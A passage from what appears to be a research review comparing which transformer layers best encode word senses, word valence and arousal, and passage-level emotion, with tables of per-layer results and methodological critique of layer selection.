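Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, tested a 32-block version of Llama 2 on WiC. At each layer, they computed the cosine between the target word's vectors in the two sentences and answered "same sense" if it exceeded a threshold. They chose each layer's threshold on 638 development pairs, then measured accuracy on 1,400 test pairs.

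A decoder is at a disadvantage here because it can't read the words after the target. It is trained to predict the next word, and seeing later words would make that trivial. In "the bank of the river" and "the bank to save money", the only word before "bank" is "the", so the two vectors for "bank" are identical at every layer and no threshold can separate them.

Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the input. In one version, they repeated the sentence and read the word's vector from the second copy, which comes after the whole first copy, including "river". In another, they asked what the word means "in one word" and read the vector of the prompt's final colon.

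| Model and input | Vector read | Best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, sentence once | the word | 11 | 63.6% |
| Llama 2, sentence twice | the word, second copy | 8 | 68.1% |
| Llama 2, question about the word | final colon | 21 | 72.7% |
| BERT-large, sentence once | the word | 22 | 71.0% |

Repeating the sentence adds 4.5 points, so the missing context matters, but it explains little of the gap between nouns and verbs. Liu and colleagues suggest that verbs do worse because they more often lack earlier context, since 19.2% of the target verbs begin their sentence, compared with 14.3% of the nouns. But repeating the sentence only reduces the nouns' lead from 8.1 points to 7.1.

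When Liu and colleagues read the vector of the word itself, accuracy rises through the lower layers of Llama 2 and then falls. They conclude that the lower layers encode word meaning and the higher ones handle prediction, but their results for other tokens suggest a narrower conclusion. In the doubled sentence, accuracy keeps rising with depth at the token just before the second "bank", where the model should be predicting "bank". They describe the same trend for the colon, although its best layer is 21, so accuracy there must level off or dip slightly after that. At both positions, the next word depends on the word's sense. The sense therefore stays available in late layers where it helps predict the next word, while the word's own vector reflects it less well.

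For all the scores in the table, Liu and colleagues standardised the vectors before computing the cosine. Standardising raised accuracy by 1.6 to 3.6 points and moved the best layer from 6 to 11 for the single sentence and from 28 to 21 for the colon.

The thresholds came from separate data, but the best layers appear to have been chosen on the test data. With 1,400 pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.2 points. If errors correlate at .9 between layers, the flat-profile formula implies that the best layer's accuracy is inflated by about 0.8 points. That is too small to explain the differences between inputs, but it leaves the exact best layer uncertain.

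### Separating senses in encoders

Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025), in *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, set the harder task of picking the right sense from all those listed for a word. They used SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators marked each word's sense, and example sentences from the Oxford Dictionary of English. For each sense, they averaged the vectors of its training examples into a centroid. They then assigned each test example to the sense with the closest centroid by cosine similarity, considering only senses of the same word and part of speech. They excluded words with one sense and senses with fewer than five examples, leaving about three senses per word.

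The table gives F1 scores on SemCor for four encoders with 12 blocks.

| Model | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (uncased) | 46.7 | 69.2 (layer 10) | 69.1 | 67.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 49.1 | 69.7 (layer 10) | 69.1 | 65.6 |
| ELECTRA-base | 48.2 | 70.2 (layer 9) | 69.2 | 67.0 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 49.0 | 71.1 (layers 7 and 8) | 68.0 | 55.2 |

Layer 1 is by far the worst in every model, whereas it was among the best layers in several of the type-level tests by Vulić and colleagues. One would expect this if context builds up with depth.

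DeBERTa's last layer scores 15.9 points below its best layer on SemCor and 14.5 points below it on the dictionary examples (75.9 against 90.5). Most of that drop occurs in the last block, since layer 11 is only about 3 points below the best layer on either dataset. The evidence for avoiding DeBERTa's last layer is therefore much stronger than the evidence for choosing layer 7 or 8.

Teglia and colleagues attribute the different peaks to training. BERT and RoBERTa learn to restore masked words, while ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3 learn to detect which words in a text another network has replaced. Detecting replacements needs only a yes or no for each token, so the last layer may well discard distinctions between senses. But the training task can't be the whole explanation, because ELECTRA also learns to detect replacements, yet it peaks on SemCor just one layer before BERT and loses only 3.2 points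 by its last layer.

The geometry of the vectors may also contribute to the loss of accuracy. Between layers 8 and 12 of DeBERTa, the average cosine on SemCor rises from .58 to .82 for two examples of the same sense and from .46 to .79 for examples of different senses, so the gap shrinks from .12 to .03. Teglia and colleagues used raw cosines, so standardising might recover some of the lost accuracy, as it did for XLNet's last layer in the word-similarity tests.

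They also trained a classifier on top of DeBERTa's first seven blocks and another on top of all twelve, and adjusted the network's own weights in both cases. Both reached an F1 of 79.5 on a standard test of sense disambiguation. The top five blocks were evidently unnecessary for this task, but the result doesn't show what the last layer originally contained, because training changed it.

Teglia and colleagues split their data 80/20 into training and test sets, with no validation set, and chose the best layers on the test data. Their two datasets allow a rough check on that choice. If we pick each model's best layer on the dictionary examples and score it on SemCor, DeBERTa loses nothing compared with its best SemCor layer, BERT-base loses 0.1 points, RoBERTa loses 0.6, and ELECTRA, whose best layer on the dictionary examples is layer 5, loses 1.9. DeBERTa's peak also stayed at layers 7 and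 8 when the team limited every sense to exactly five examples.

### Senses that move apart and partly back

Another approach is to measure how far apart the senses lie, without asking the vectors to classify anything. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, did this for words with two unrelated meanings, using ten sentences for each meaning. They converted cosines to angles, corrected for the similarity of random words, and computed

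D = similarity within a sense − similarity across senses

in degrees. They tested 21 models and found no depth that was best for all of them. In English, DeBERTa-v3-large reached the highest D, 25.3, exactly halfway up. GPT-2-XL reached 15.8 at its last layer, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 16.9 in the lowest third. DeBERTa's lead over a model nearly 20 times its size may owe something to its access to later words, because the decoders read each sentence only once.

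The peak layer also depends on the language. DeBERTa-v3-base peaks at layer 5 in English and layer 8 in Chinese, while GPT-2-XL peaks at layer 48 in English and layer 29 in Chinese. But GPT-2's Chinese curves are almost flat, with D never above about 2.5, so the location of their peaks means little. Ma and colleagues chose each best layer using the same words on which they reported its score.

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares the distance between a word's two vectors with the difference in predicted next words. In Qwen2.5-32B (64 blocks), the median cosine distance was .38 in the early layers, .63 in the middle and .42 in the late layers. GPT-2-small and Llama-3.2-3B showed the same rise and fall, but the predictions in all three models kept diverging until the end. Scott and colleagues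 conclude that the late layers still distinguish the senses, in a form that cosine distance captures poorly.

To test this, they swapped the word's vectors between two sentences at one layer and let the model continue. After swaps in the late layers, about 95% of the ten most likely next words matched those of the sentence the vector came from. Some of this match is unavoidable because the model predicts the next word from the final layer's vector at that position, so a swap near the last layer must carry the prediction with it, regardless of why the two vectors differ.

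Word sense is also a less certain explanation for the distance between an ambiguous word's two vectors than the study suggests. One of the study's pairs is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". A decoder uses only the words up to and including "bank" to compute its vector, and these don't settle its sense in either sentence. The two vectors therefore differ mainly because of the word's position and the unrelated words before it. Scott and colleagues also compared sentences with their words reordered, such as a cat chasing a mouse and a mouse chasing a cat. In Llama's middle layers, the median distance was .22 for the reordered sentences and .55 for the ambiguous words. But the reordered sentences share nearly all their words, so they don't show how far apart two uses of the same sense would be in unrelated sentences.

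The subtraction in D provides that comparison. With this subtraction, the English curves for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 still rise and then decline, so the pattern in those two families probably reflects sense. GPT-2's curves rise for longer and peak in the top third of layers. Scott and colleagues drew the boundaries between early, middle and late layers after seeing their first results, which slightly favours the middle group.

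*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* adds some indirect support for an early peak in Llama models. Its measure of how strongly word identity shapes the vectors falls from .911 at layer 0 of LLaMA-2-13B to .262 at layer 10, then rises to .476 at layer 20. The table covers only every fifth layer and stops at layer 20, halfway through the network. The lowest reported value is a quarter of the way up, the same relative depth where Liu and colleagues got their best result from the repeated sentence.

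### What remains of the word itself

Li and Subramani used linear probes to identify a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked". If a network gradually replaced words with their meanings, the probes' accuracy should fall steadily with depth. The table shows their accuracy for English at five depths.

| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | .858 | .773 | .665 | .564 | .507 |
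| DeBERTa-v3-large | .914 | .805 | .673 | .482 | .309 |
| Gemma-2-2B | .944 | .817 | .694 | .792 | .728 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .916 | .952 | .769 | .808 | .781 |
| OLMo-2-7B | .832 | .883 | .755 | .808 | .763 |

A steady decline fits the two encoders but not the three decoders. In the decoders, accuracy drops in the middle layers, partly recovers by three quarters of the way up, and then slips again. In Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B, it is also higher a quarter of the way up than at the embedding layer.

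Probe accuracy for inflection, such as whether a word is plural or in the past tense, hardly changes with depth and stays at about .9 or above in all of these models. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the contrast with base forms partly reflects difficulty, because a probe has to choose among far more base forms than inflections. Still, if the models discarded surface form in favour of meaning, the "-ed" of "walked" would probably not remain so easy to detect through the last layers.

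For base forms, probe accuracy is highest at the embedding in both BERT-base and DeBERTa-v3-large, but selectivity is highest in later layers. It peaks between a quarter and halfway up in BERT-base and a quarter of the way up in DeBERTa-v3-large (.183, against .062 at the embedding). Selectivity in BERT-base was only .09 to .13, so most of the probe's accuracy comes from recognising individual word forms. The rest presumably reflects some grouping of "walk" with "walked".

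Scores taken during the training of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B support the same conclusion, as accuracy on base forms tended to fall while selectivity rose. The depths in the table are fixed, so none of these figures involves picking a best layer. The probes had separate training, validation and test sets.

### Where surface wording causes the most errors

Wording may still affect a layer's representations even when a probe can't identify the words. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* tests the influence of wording with sets of three sentences. One set has a sentence about a motorcycle parked inside a building, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that copies the original but changes "inside" to "outside". The distractor shares more words with the original than the paraphrase does, but it contradicts the original. A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase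 are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The paper applies this test to versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and to two embedding models.

In the ordinary language models, success with averaged token vectors often dipped in the middle layers, roughly 40% to 60% of the way up, before recovering. Errors caused by wording therefore peak in the same layers where linear probes were worst at identifying the token.

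This is less contradictory than it sounds, because two sentences with the same words can have similar vectors even if no probe can tell which words they are. Suppose a sentence has eight tokens and a distractor replaces one of them, changing that token's vector by a length δ. If the other seven vectors stay the same, the average moves by only δ/8, or .125δ. A paraphrase may change all eight. If these changes have the same length and unrelated directions, the average moves by

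√8 · δ/8 ≈ .35δ

The paraphrase is then nearly three times as far away as the distractor. For the layer to pass, attention must spread the effect of "outside" to the other tokens, or the network must bring the vectors of the paraphrase's different words closer together. The calculation doesn't explain why the errors peak at mid-depth. One possible cause is the very large first-token vector that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in the middle layers of decoders, which would dominate any average that includes it. But that vector couldn't explain the dip in naming individual tokens.

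In these decoders, word identity becomes harder to read in the middle layers without a matching gain in meaning, then partly returns in later layers as the semantic scores improve. If each layer instead traded some word identity for semantic content, errors due to wording would fall as the words became harder to read. Performance on text classification, retrieval and sentence similarity also dips in the middle layers and peaks in the last few, though not consistently in the last one. This conflicts with the results of Skean and colleagues, who often found the best whole-text vectors near the middle, so the dip may depend on the model.

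Training for semantic similarity reduces but does not remove the influence of wording. The embedding models were nearly perfect on sentences that differed in a name but struggled when only an attribute or a relation changed. Wording also distorts BERTScore, a popular automatic score for summaries, computed here from token vectors at layer 40 of a large DeBERTa model. In 64% of 500 cases, the real summary scored no higher than a text that reused the document's words but was meant to convey none of its content.

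The same team trained linear probes to identify word senses in Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy again dipped in the middle layers, and the later layers did no better than the early ones. The probe chose among the 1,000 most frequent senses of all words together, so it could get many answers right without using context, by recognising the word and predicting its most common sense. Its dip may therefore largely repeat the dip in word identity. Recognising the word was no help in the task Teglia and colleagues used, which compared only the senses of the word in question, so their very low scores at layer 1 don't necessarily contradict the Gemma result.

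### Why the peaks disagree

The best layers are easier to compare when each is given as a share of its model's depth. "Nearest sense" is the centroid test on SemCor, and D is the angular gap between senses in English.

| Model | Test | Vector read | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | WiC | the word, second copy | 8 of 32 | 25% |
| Llama 2 | WiC | the word | 11 of 32 | 34% |
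| Llama 2 | WiC | final colon | 21 of 32 | 66% |
| BERT-large | WiC | the word | 22 of 24 | 92% |
| BERT-large | D | the word | 15 of 24 | 63% |
| BERT-base | Nearest sense | the word | 10 of 12 | 83% |
| BERT-base | D | the word | 7 of 12 | 58% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | Nearest sense | the word | 7 and 8 of 12 | 58% and 67% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | D | the word | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| GPT-2-XL | D | the word | 48 of 48 | 100% |

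None of these layers seems to have been chosen using data separate from the test data. Choosing the best layer on the test data could easily shift a peak by a layer or two, but it is unlikely to explain the largest differences.

Token position has a large effect on which layer is best. In Llama 2, the best layer is 25% of the way up at the repeated word and 66% at the colon, on the same sentence pairs. The wording of the input also changes, so position may not explain the whole shift.

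The choice of test matters almost as much. BERT-large peaks 92% of the way through its layers on WiC but 63% of the way through by D, and the other two encoders tested both ways also peak earlier by D. This is probably because D measures only the average gap between senses, while a classifier's accuracy also depends on how much the vectors vary around that average. A later layer with a smaller gap but much less variation can produce fewer mistakes. The tests also use different material, since D is based on words with unrelated meanings, while dictionary senses are often close in meaning.

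Architecture is the hardest factor to isolate, but a model's family, with its particular training, predicts the peak layer better than whether the model is an encoder or a decoder. On WiC, the word's own vector works best 92% of the way through the layers of BERT-large and 25% or 34% of the way through those of Llama 2, which fits the idea that a decoder's late layers shift toward predicting the next word. But GPT-2-XL, also a decoder, separates word senses most at its last layer. BERT and DeBERTa, both encoders, peak at different depths on the same test.

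The disagreements look smaller when measured by accuracy. In the nearest-sense test, the layers with the highest D score 68.0 for BERT-base and 69.9 for DeBERTa, which is 1.3 and 1.2 points below each model's best layer. Ma and colleagues found the highest-D layers using different words and sentences, so for this test they count as chosen on separate data. Using the highest-D layer instead of the last one raises accuracy by nearly 15 points for DeBERTa but makes practically no difference for BERT-base.

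## Where valence, arousal and emotion peak

Studies of affect in language models measure at least three things, which may peak at different depths. The first is the rated valence of a single word, such as how pleasant people find "holiday". The second is the emotion a passage expresses, which may not depend on any one word. For example, "The phone finally rang, and it was her" can express relief without naming it. The third is a direction inside the model, which researchers build by averaging hidden states over many emotional texts and then compare with human ratings. Even for valence alone, the best layers range from layer 0 to nearly the top of the network.

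### GPT-2 and the pleasantness of words

An early layer-by-layer test of word valence comes from Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *VAST*. They trained no probe. Instead, they compared each word's vector with those of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant reference words:

s(w) = (mean cosine with pleasant words − mean cosine with unpleasant words) / standard deviation of all 50 cosines

A layer's score is the correlation between s(w) and people's ratings. For the 12-block GPT-2, 399 rated words appeared in four kinds of context: a random Reddit comment, the neutral frame "This is [word]", a sentence that matches the word's valence ("It is very pleasant to think of [word]"), and one that clashes with it.

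| Context | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 12, eight directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clashing | .55 | .14 | .54 |
| Random | .72 | .17 | .58 |
| Neutral | .76 | .32 | .76 |
| Matching | .77 | .42 | .85 |

At layer 8, the clashing, random and neutral contexts score within .01 of one another, and in higher layers their scores diverge. Wolfe and Caliskan conclude that layer 8 best represents the word itself and that context dominates in later layers. But the clashing contexts still score .55 at layer 11, which means that the word outweighs its context there. If the vectors reflected only the sentence, the correlation would be negative.

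Results from the matching contexts need more caution because the researchers chose each sentence using the word's human rating, so a vector that held only the sentence would also score well. The neutral frame contains no information about the rating, which makes it the better guide to word valence.

The collapse at layer 12 comes mostly from the geometry of the vectors. Eight coordinates make up more than 80% of the vector's length there, and removing the eight directions of greatest variation brings the neutral score back to .76.

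The layer where valence peaks also depends on whether the tokenizer splits the word. Wolfe and Caliskan used the Warriner lexicon, in which online workers rated 13,915 English words for valence, arousal and dominance. They took 5,494 words that GPT-2 splits into subwords and the same number that have their own token. The whole words scored highest at layer 0 (.70), while the split words peaked at layer 8 (.46). XLNet showed the same pattern, peaking at layer 0 for whole words (.72) and layer 5 for split words (.45). Split words are also rarer, and the study didn't control for frequency, so their lower peak may be partly due to the network seeing them less often in training. Their later peak makes sense regardless, because a network first has to combine a split word's fragments. A word list with more rare words will tend to give a later peak.

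### What vectors without layers already contain

Static word vectors are a useful baseline because no transformer block has processed them. In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, Plisiecki (2026) regressed the Warriner ratings on GloVe vectors and got correlations of .73 for valence, .67 for dominance and .58 for arousal. The study reports no held-out test, but the regressions used at most 80 components for more than 13,000 words, so overfitting should be slight.

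Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, tested Llama 3.1-8B on a longer list of 44,728 rated words. To find the valence and arousal axes, they started with GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, and subtracted the average hidden state of neutral comments from the average for each emotion. They then asked the model to rate the valence and arousal of the 27 emotion names, and fitted one axis to each set of these ratings rather than to the human word ratings. When they projected the words onto these axes, valence correlated best with human ratings at layer 6 of 32, and arousal at layer 7. With so many words, choosing the best of 32 layers should raise either correlation by less than .01.

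| Vectors | Words | Source of the axis | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Warriner lexicon | ratings of the same words | .73 | .58 |
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 5,494 one-token words | pleasant and unpleasant reference words | .70 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1-8B, layers 6 and 7 | 44,728 words | emotional Reddit comments | .71 | .23 |

These figures fit poorly with the claim that word valence builds up with depth. A 32-block network scores about the same as vectors made without any blocks, and GPT-2 does nearly as well before its first block. Wolfe and Caliskan's scoring method allows a closer comparison, because earlier work had used it on static vectors and reached .88. In the neutral frame, GPT-2's layer 8 reached .87 after two directions were removed, and GPT-Neo, a decoder with 2.7 billion parameters, reached .89. *Representing Affect Information in Word Embeddings* (2022) similarly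 found that BERT sometimes did worse than GloVe at predicting affect.

Embedding tables also show some sorting by pleasantness. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* found one cluster in RoBERTa's table around "incredible", "fantastic" and "amazing" and another around "horrible", "disgusting" and "terrible". The sorting is incomplete, since a third cluster groups "excitement" with "sadness" and "anxiety".

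These results don't rule out that the layers add information, because the rows of the table differ in both training and words. The GloVe regression was trained on thousands of word ratings, while Sun and colleagues' axes were derived from passages and then applied to words. A probe trained on word ratings could score much higher in Llama and might peak at a different layer. Tikhomirova and Wulff trained such probes and placed valence among the deeper of their 58 properties. The word sets also differ. One-token words are common, while a list of 44,728 must include many rare words. The 399 words in the context experiment are mostly very pleasant or very unpleasant, which raises correlations. Measuring what depth adds would require fitting the same probe to the same words using GloVe vectors, layer 0 and every later layer of the transformer.

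### Why arousal is harder to read from a word

Arousal scores are lower than valence scores in nearly every study that reports both. Part of the reason is that people agree less about it. *Bootstrapping a Lexicon for Emotional Arousal in Software Engineering* (2017) cites correlations between groups of Warriner's raters of .47 to .52 for arousal, against .79 to .83 for valence. Suppose the groups are random halves of the raters and their averages correlate at ρ. The highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach with the full average is then

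√(2ρ / (1 + ρ))

This ceiling is about .82 for arousal and .95 for valence. Dividing the GloVe scores by these ceilings gives .71 for arousal and .77 for valence, which shrinks the gap from .15 to about .06. Noisy ratings could therefore plausibly account for more than half of GloVe's arousal gap, though this is a rough estimate because the groups may have differed by more than chance.

Noise in the arousal ratings can't account for the gap in Llama. If the model represented arousal as well as valence, a drop from .71 to .23 would require about nine tenths of the variance in the arousal ratings to be noise. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to missing context, since the intensity of a situation can't be judged from a single word. The software engineering study offers some support for this, as both raters had trouble with words that fit several contexts, and their arousal ratings correlated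 at only .32. But the people who rated the words saw no context either, and GloVe reaches .58 without any.

A more likely cause is that the arousal axis came from emotional passages. The calm end of Plisiecki's GloVe axis has words such as "shelf", "drawer" and "cottage". An axis fitted to 27 emotions runs from states such as relief and sadness to anger and excitement. That range includes nothing like these everyday objects, so the axis may order emotions well but still misplace most ordinary nouns.

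Very pleasant and very unpleasant words both tend to be arousing, so plotting arousal against valence gives a V, which creates another difficulty for linear probes. If three words have valences of −1, 0 and 1 and arousals of 1, 0 and 1, valence determines arousal completely, yet their correlation is zero, so a linear probe can't get arousal from a valence coordinate. Either the vector needs a separate direction for arousal, or the probe has to be non-linear.

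Arousal also seems to spread over more directions than valence does. The GloVe regression used 18 components for valence and 80 for arousal, although Plisiecki chose these numbers partly to keep the results stable and interpretable. In Llama, a single component of the emotion vectors correlated with the model's own valence ratings at up to .89, while the best single component for arousal reached .54.

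Models may pick up valence more easily than arousal because they learn from neighbouring words. *Block-Segmentation Vectors for Arousal Prediction using Semi-supervised Learning* (2022) shows text samples in which words of similar valence, such as "dying" and "cancer", appear close together, while arousing and calm words are more mixed. These samples are only illustrations and don't measure how large the difference is.

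Better human data would help to separate these explanations. *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (2026) collected human judgments of 50 words, each shown alone and then in two sentences. With enough such ratings, researchers could test a word's hidden state against its affect in a given sentence rather than the word's average affect.

### Emotion in whole passages

Probe accuracy for a passage's emotion usually peaks in the middle of the network or later, but word counts alone can predict much of that emotion. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained a linear probe to classify passages into ten emotions. Cross-validation on the training data selected layer 11, though accuracy was similar from layer 8 to layer 17. The layer 11 probe scored 63.6% on held-out passages, while a classifier that used only weighted word counts scored 54.6%. Chance is 10%, so the word-count classifier achieved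 about five sixths of the probe's improvement over chance.

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) compared five depths and found the highest accuracy halfway up LLaMA 3.2-3B and three quarters of the way up Qwen3-4B. At layer 0, both models scored 14%, which is chance for seven classes. The input embeddings must still contain some emotional information, because word counts predict emotion well. If the probe reads a single token at the end of the passage, that token's layer-0 vector can't depend on the earlier words. The rise over the first quarter of the network, to more than 60% in Qwen and 70% in LLaMA, would then partly come from attention gathering information already in the separate word vectors.

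In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) tested whether the arrangement of emotions in each layer matches human ratings. They ran Reddit comments through Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B and averaged the hidden states over each prompt. They then trained a classifier to separate each pair of emotions and used its accuracy as the distance between them. They turned these distances into a two-dimensional map, then rotated and scaled it to fit human valence and arousal ratings of the emotion words. The fit was better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and in 17 of Mistral's 32, including the last 14.

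These counts show how widely the arrangement appears, not where it is strongest. The classifiers separated emotions best at layer 20 in Gemma and layer 27 in Mistral, or 48% and 84% of the way up. Gemma's average accuracy was above .9 in every layer, so its best layer was only slightly better than the rest, while Mistral's ranged from about .55 to .89. Choi and Weber kept only comments that the model labelled correctly, around 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral, so their maps describe the clearest examples.

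Very easy tests don't reveal much about which layer is best, because many layers can get nearly perfect scores. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), for example, probes reached an AUROC of at least .998 in all six models on text full of emotional keywords.

Very early peaks may also reflect probes' reliance on surface cues such as sentence length. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests this explanation because it found that some components of emotion occasionally peaked in the first layers, but probes trained there did poorly on later layers. The explanation is plausible, though a probe can also fail on a later layer because the same information lies along a different direction there.

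### Directions built from stories

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a study of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several teams have since applied its method to open models. A language model writes short stories in which characters feel a given emotion, but the text never names it. The researchers average the hidden states over the stories to get one vector per emotion, and remove the directions that vary most in neutral text. They then find the principal components, the directions along which the emotion vectors differ most. The usual valence score is the correlation between human valence ratings and the emotions' positions on the first component. The usual arousal score is calculated the same way, using arousal ratings and the second component.

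van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used nine stories per emotion and had each of their two models read stories by both. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, used 1,200 stories per emotion, all by Claude. Hollowell counts the output of the first block as layer 0.

| Model | Writer of the stories | Best layer, valence | Best layer, arousal |
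|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B (42 blocks) | Gemma | 16 (.83) | 31 (.41) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 13 (.79) | 40 (.21) |
| Apertus-8B (32 blocks) | Gemma | 31 (.76) | 26 (.45) |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 23 (.72) | 18 (.17) |
| Gemma 2 27B (46 blocks) | Claude | 34 (.75) | 38 (.74) |

Valence peaks at similar values in Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B, but at very different depths. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaks before the middle of the network. With the Apertus stories, it falls almost to zero by layer 18 and recovers to only about .2 in the final layers. In Apertus-8B, valence stays near zero for the first half of the network and passes .60 at layer 21.

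This score can fall even if the layer hasn't lost valence. Suppose the emotion vectors vary along two perpendicular directions. One is valence, with a variance of 4, and the other is something else, such as whether the stories are about other people, with a variance of 3. The first principal component is then valence, and the correlation is 1. If the second variance grows to 5 in the next layer, the first component becomes the other direction and the correlation drops to 0, although the valence direction hasn't changed.

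Something like this may have happened in Gemma-4-E4B. van der Ben and colleagues found that the overall arrangement of its emotion vectors stayed similar across all layers, including those where the valence score collapsed. Fitting valence to several components at once, as Sun and colleagues did, would show whether valence had only moved to another component.

This problem is clearer for arousal. In Gemma 2 27B, arousal's correlation with the second component changes sign several times before layer 27. At layer 26 the second component alone gives .41, while the second and third together give .71. By layer 40 the figures are .73 and .81. Most of the apparent rise in arousal over these layers therefore comes from arousal shifting onto the second component.

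The choice of stories affects arousal scores at least as much as the choice of model. Both models in van der Ben and colleagues' study scored above .40 for arousal on stories written by Gemma and no higher than .21 on stories written by Apertus. The team suggests that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity.

Hollowell also repeated the procedure with Gemma 2 27B's embedding table, averaging the input embeddings of the words in each story without running any transformer blocks. This baseline scored .48 for valence and .18 for arousal. In the model itself, valence averaged about .47 over the first 22 layers and rose to .74 in layers 27 to 34. Depth therefore improves the valence score in this model, but most of the gain comes in a short stretch around the middle. Because the baseline includes every word in a story, its scores may reflect words such as "smiled" or "funeral" as well as the emotion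 itself.

### Two-thirds depth, fixed in advance

The Anthropic study read its vectors about two thirds of the way up the network. Hollowell chose the same depth for Gemma 2 27B, layer 31, before seeing any scores. Valence scored .72 there, against .75 at its best layer, and arousal scored .67, against .74. With only 45 rated emotions, the 95% interval for valence at layer 31 runs from .54 to .85, so the loss from not searching for the best layer was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

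The rule worked less well for arousal in a smaller model. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) extended the study to six Gemma 2 models, a base and an instruction-tuned version at each of three sizes. Two thirds of the 2B model's 26 blocks is 17.33, so the main analysis used layer 17, with layer 18 preregistered as a check. In the 2B base model, arousal was .499 at layer 17 and .656 at layer 18. Arousal therefore appeared to rise by .168 from the 2B to the 27B base model when the main analysis used layer 17 of the 2B model, but by only .012 when the check used layer 18, so most of the apparent increase with model size came from rounding 17.33 down.

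Here too, the information itself probably changed little. Across the six models, the second component alone correlated with arousal at .363 to .668, but the second and third together correlated at .725 to .750. Hollowell suggests scoring arousal over a band of layers. Using both components would be another simple safeguard.

Two-thirds depth would have been a poor choice for Gemma-4-E4B because it falls at layer 28, well after the collapse in valence. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) instead searched six depths, using a development set of film-review sentences to test a valence axis built from emotional narratives. In standard models, the scores at 50% and 67% depth differed by no more than .02 AUC, so either would have worked. But models trained to imitate the output of reasoning models peaked at 86% depth or later and scored more than .20 lower at mid-depth, so a quick search on separate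 data is worth running for a new kind of model.

### Positive words early, negative words late

Valence may also affect the layer at which an emotion's name becomes readable. For each layer of the six Gemma 2 models, Hollowell multiplied the emotion vectors by the output matrix and recorded where each emotion's name ranked among the 256,000 tokens. If "proud" ranks near the top, the vector for pride gives that word a higher score than almost all others.

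After the first block of the 2B and 9B models, the median rank was 1,000 to 1,900 for the names of positive emotions and 6,700 to 11,300 for negative ones. By the last layer, the order had reversed in all six models, with medians of 13 to 25 for negative emotions and 18 to 42 for positive ones. In the 27B models, neither group was readable until about halfway through the layers, and the positive names fell below rank 10,000 one or two layers before the negative ones. Word frequency doesn't explain the early lead of positive emotions in the four smaller models, but in the 27B models the order at the first layer reversed once Hollowell controlled for it.

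This exploratory analysis measures how closely a story-based vector matches the output code for one word, so it doesn't show that the network computes pleasant meanings first. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) swapped hidden states between prompts with good and bad news and found the opposite order. Negative valence had its largest effect 14% to 27% of the way up the network, and positive valence had its largest effect at 53% to 66%.

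## Does a peak in the layer profile show where meaning is built?

A peak in the layer profile alone can't establish where the network computes a word's meaning. If a probe predicts valence (how pleasant a word is) best at layer 20, the blocks just below that layer may only have moved or reformatted information that was already in the network, and the blocks above it may never use that information.

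### The pipeline reading of BERT

The best case for inferring that a peak shows where meaning is built comes from Tenney and colleagues, who ordered linguistic tasks by their measured depth in BERT. Parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software often handled these tasks in separate steps, in much the same order, and the team concluded that BERT had rediscovered this pipeline. They found the same general order in the 12-block and 24-block versions.

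Cumulative probes are better evidence of where meaning is built than an ordinary layer profile because they measure only what each layer adds to the layers below it. Suppose single-layer probes score .50 at layer 0 and .60, .70, .75, .76 and .74 at layers 1 to 5. If a cumulative probe does as well as the best layer available to it, the gains at layers 1 to 5 are .10, .10, .05, .01 and 0, so layer 4 adds only .01 even though it has the highest score. The expected layer, which is the average layer weighted by these gains, is 1.9.

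The pipeline order holds only on average. For "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes with access only to the lower layers label Toronto as a place. With more layers, they identify it as the thing that got "smoked", then relabel it as an organisation, the sports team. The semantic role is identified before the correct type of name, the reverse of the usual order. Tenney and colleagues called their work exploratory.

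### Is there really an order?

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, challenged this reading. They began with a related study by Jawahar and colleagues (2019), who had placed surface information at the bottom of BERT, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. These are the best layers for the ten tasks in that study:

| Level | Best layers |
|---|---|
| Surface | 3, 4 |
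| Syntax | 6, 7, 9 |
| Semantics | 6, 7, 9, 9, 12 |

The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between a task's linguistic level and its best layer is .596 for all ten tasks but only .269 without the two surface tasks. The best layer therefore distinguishes surface tasks from the rest much better than it distinguishes syntactic tasks from semantic ones.

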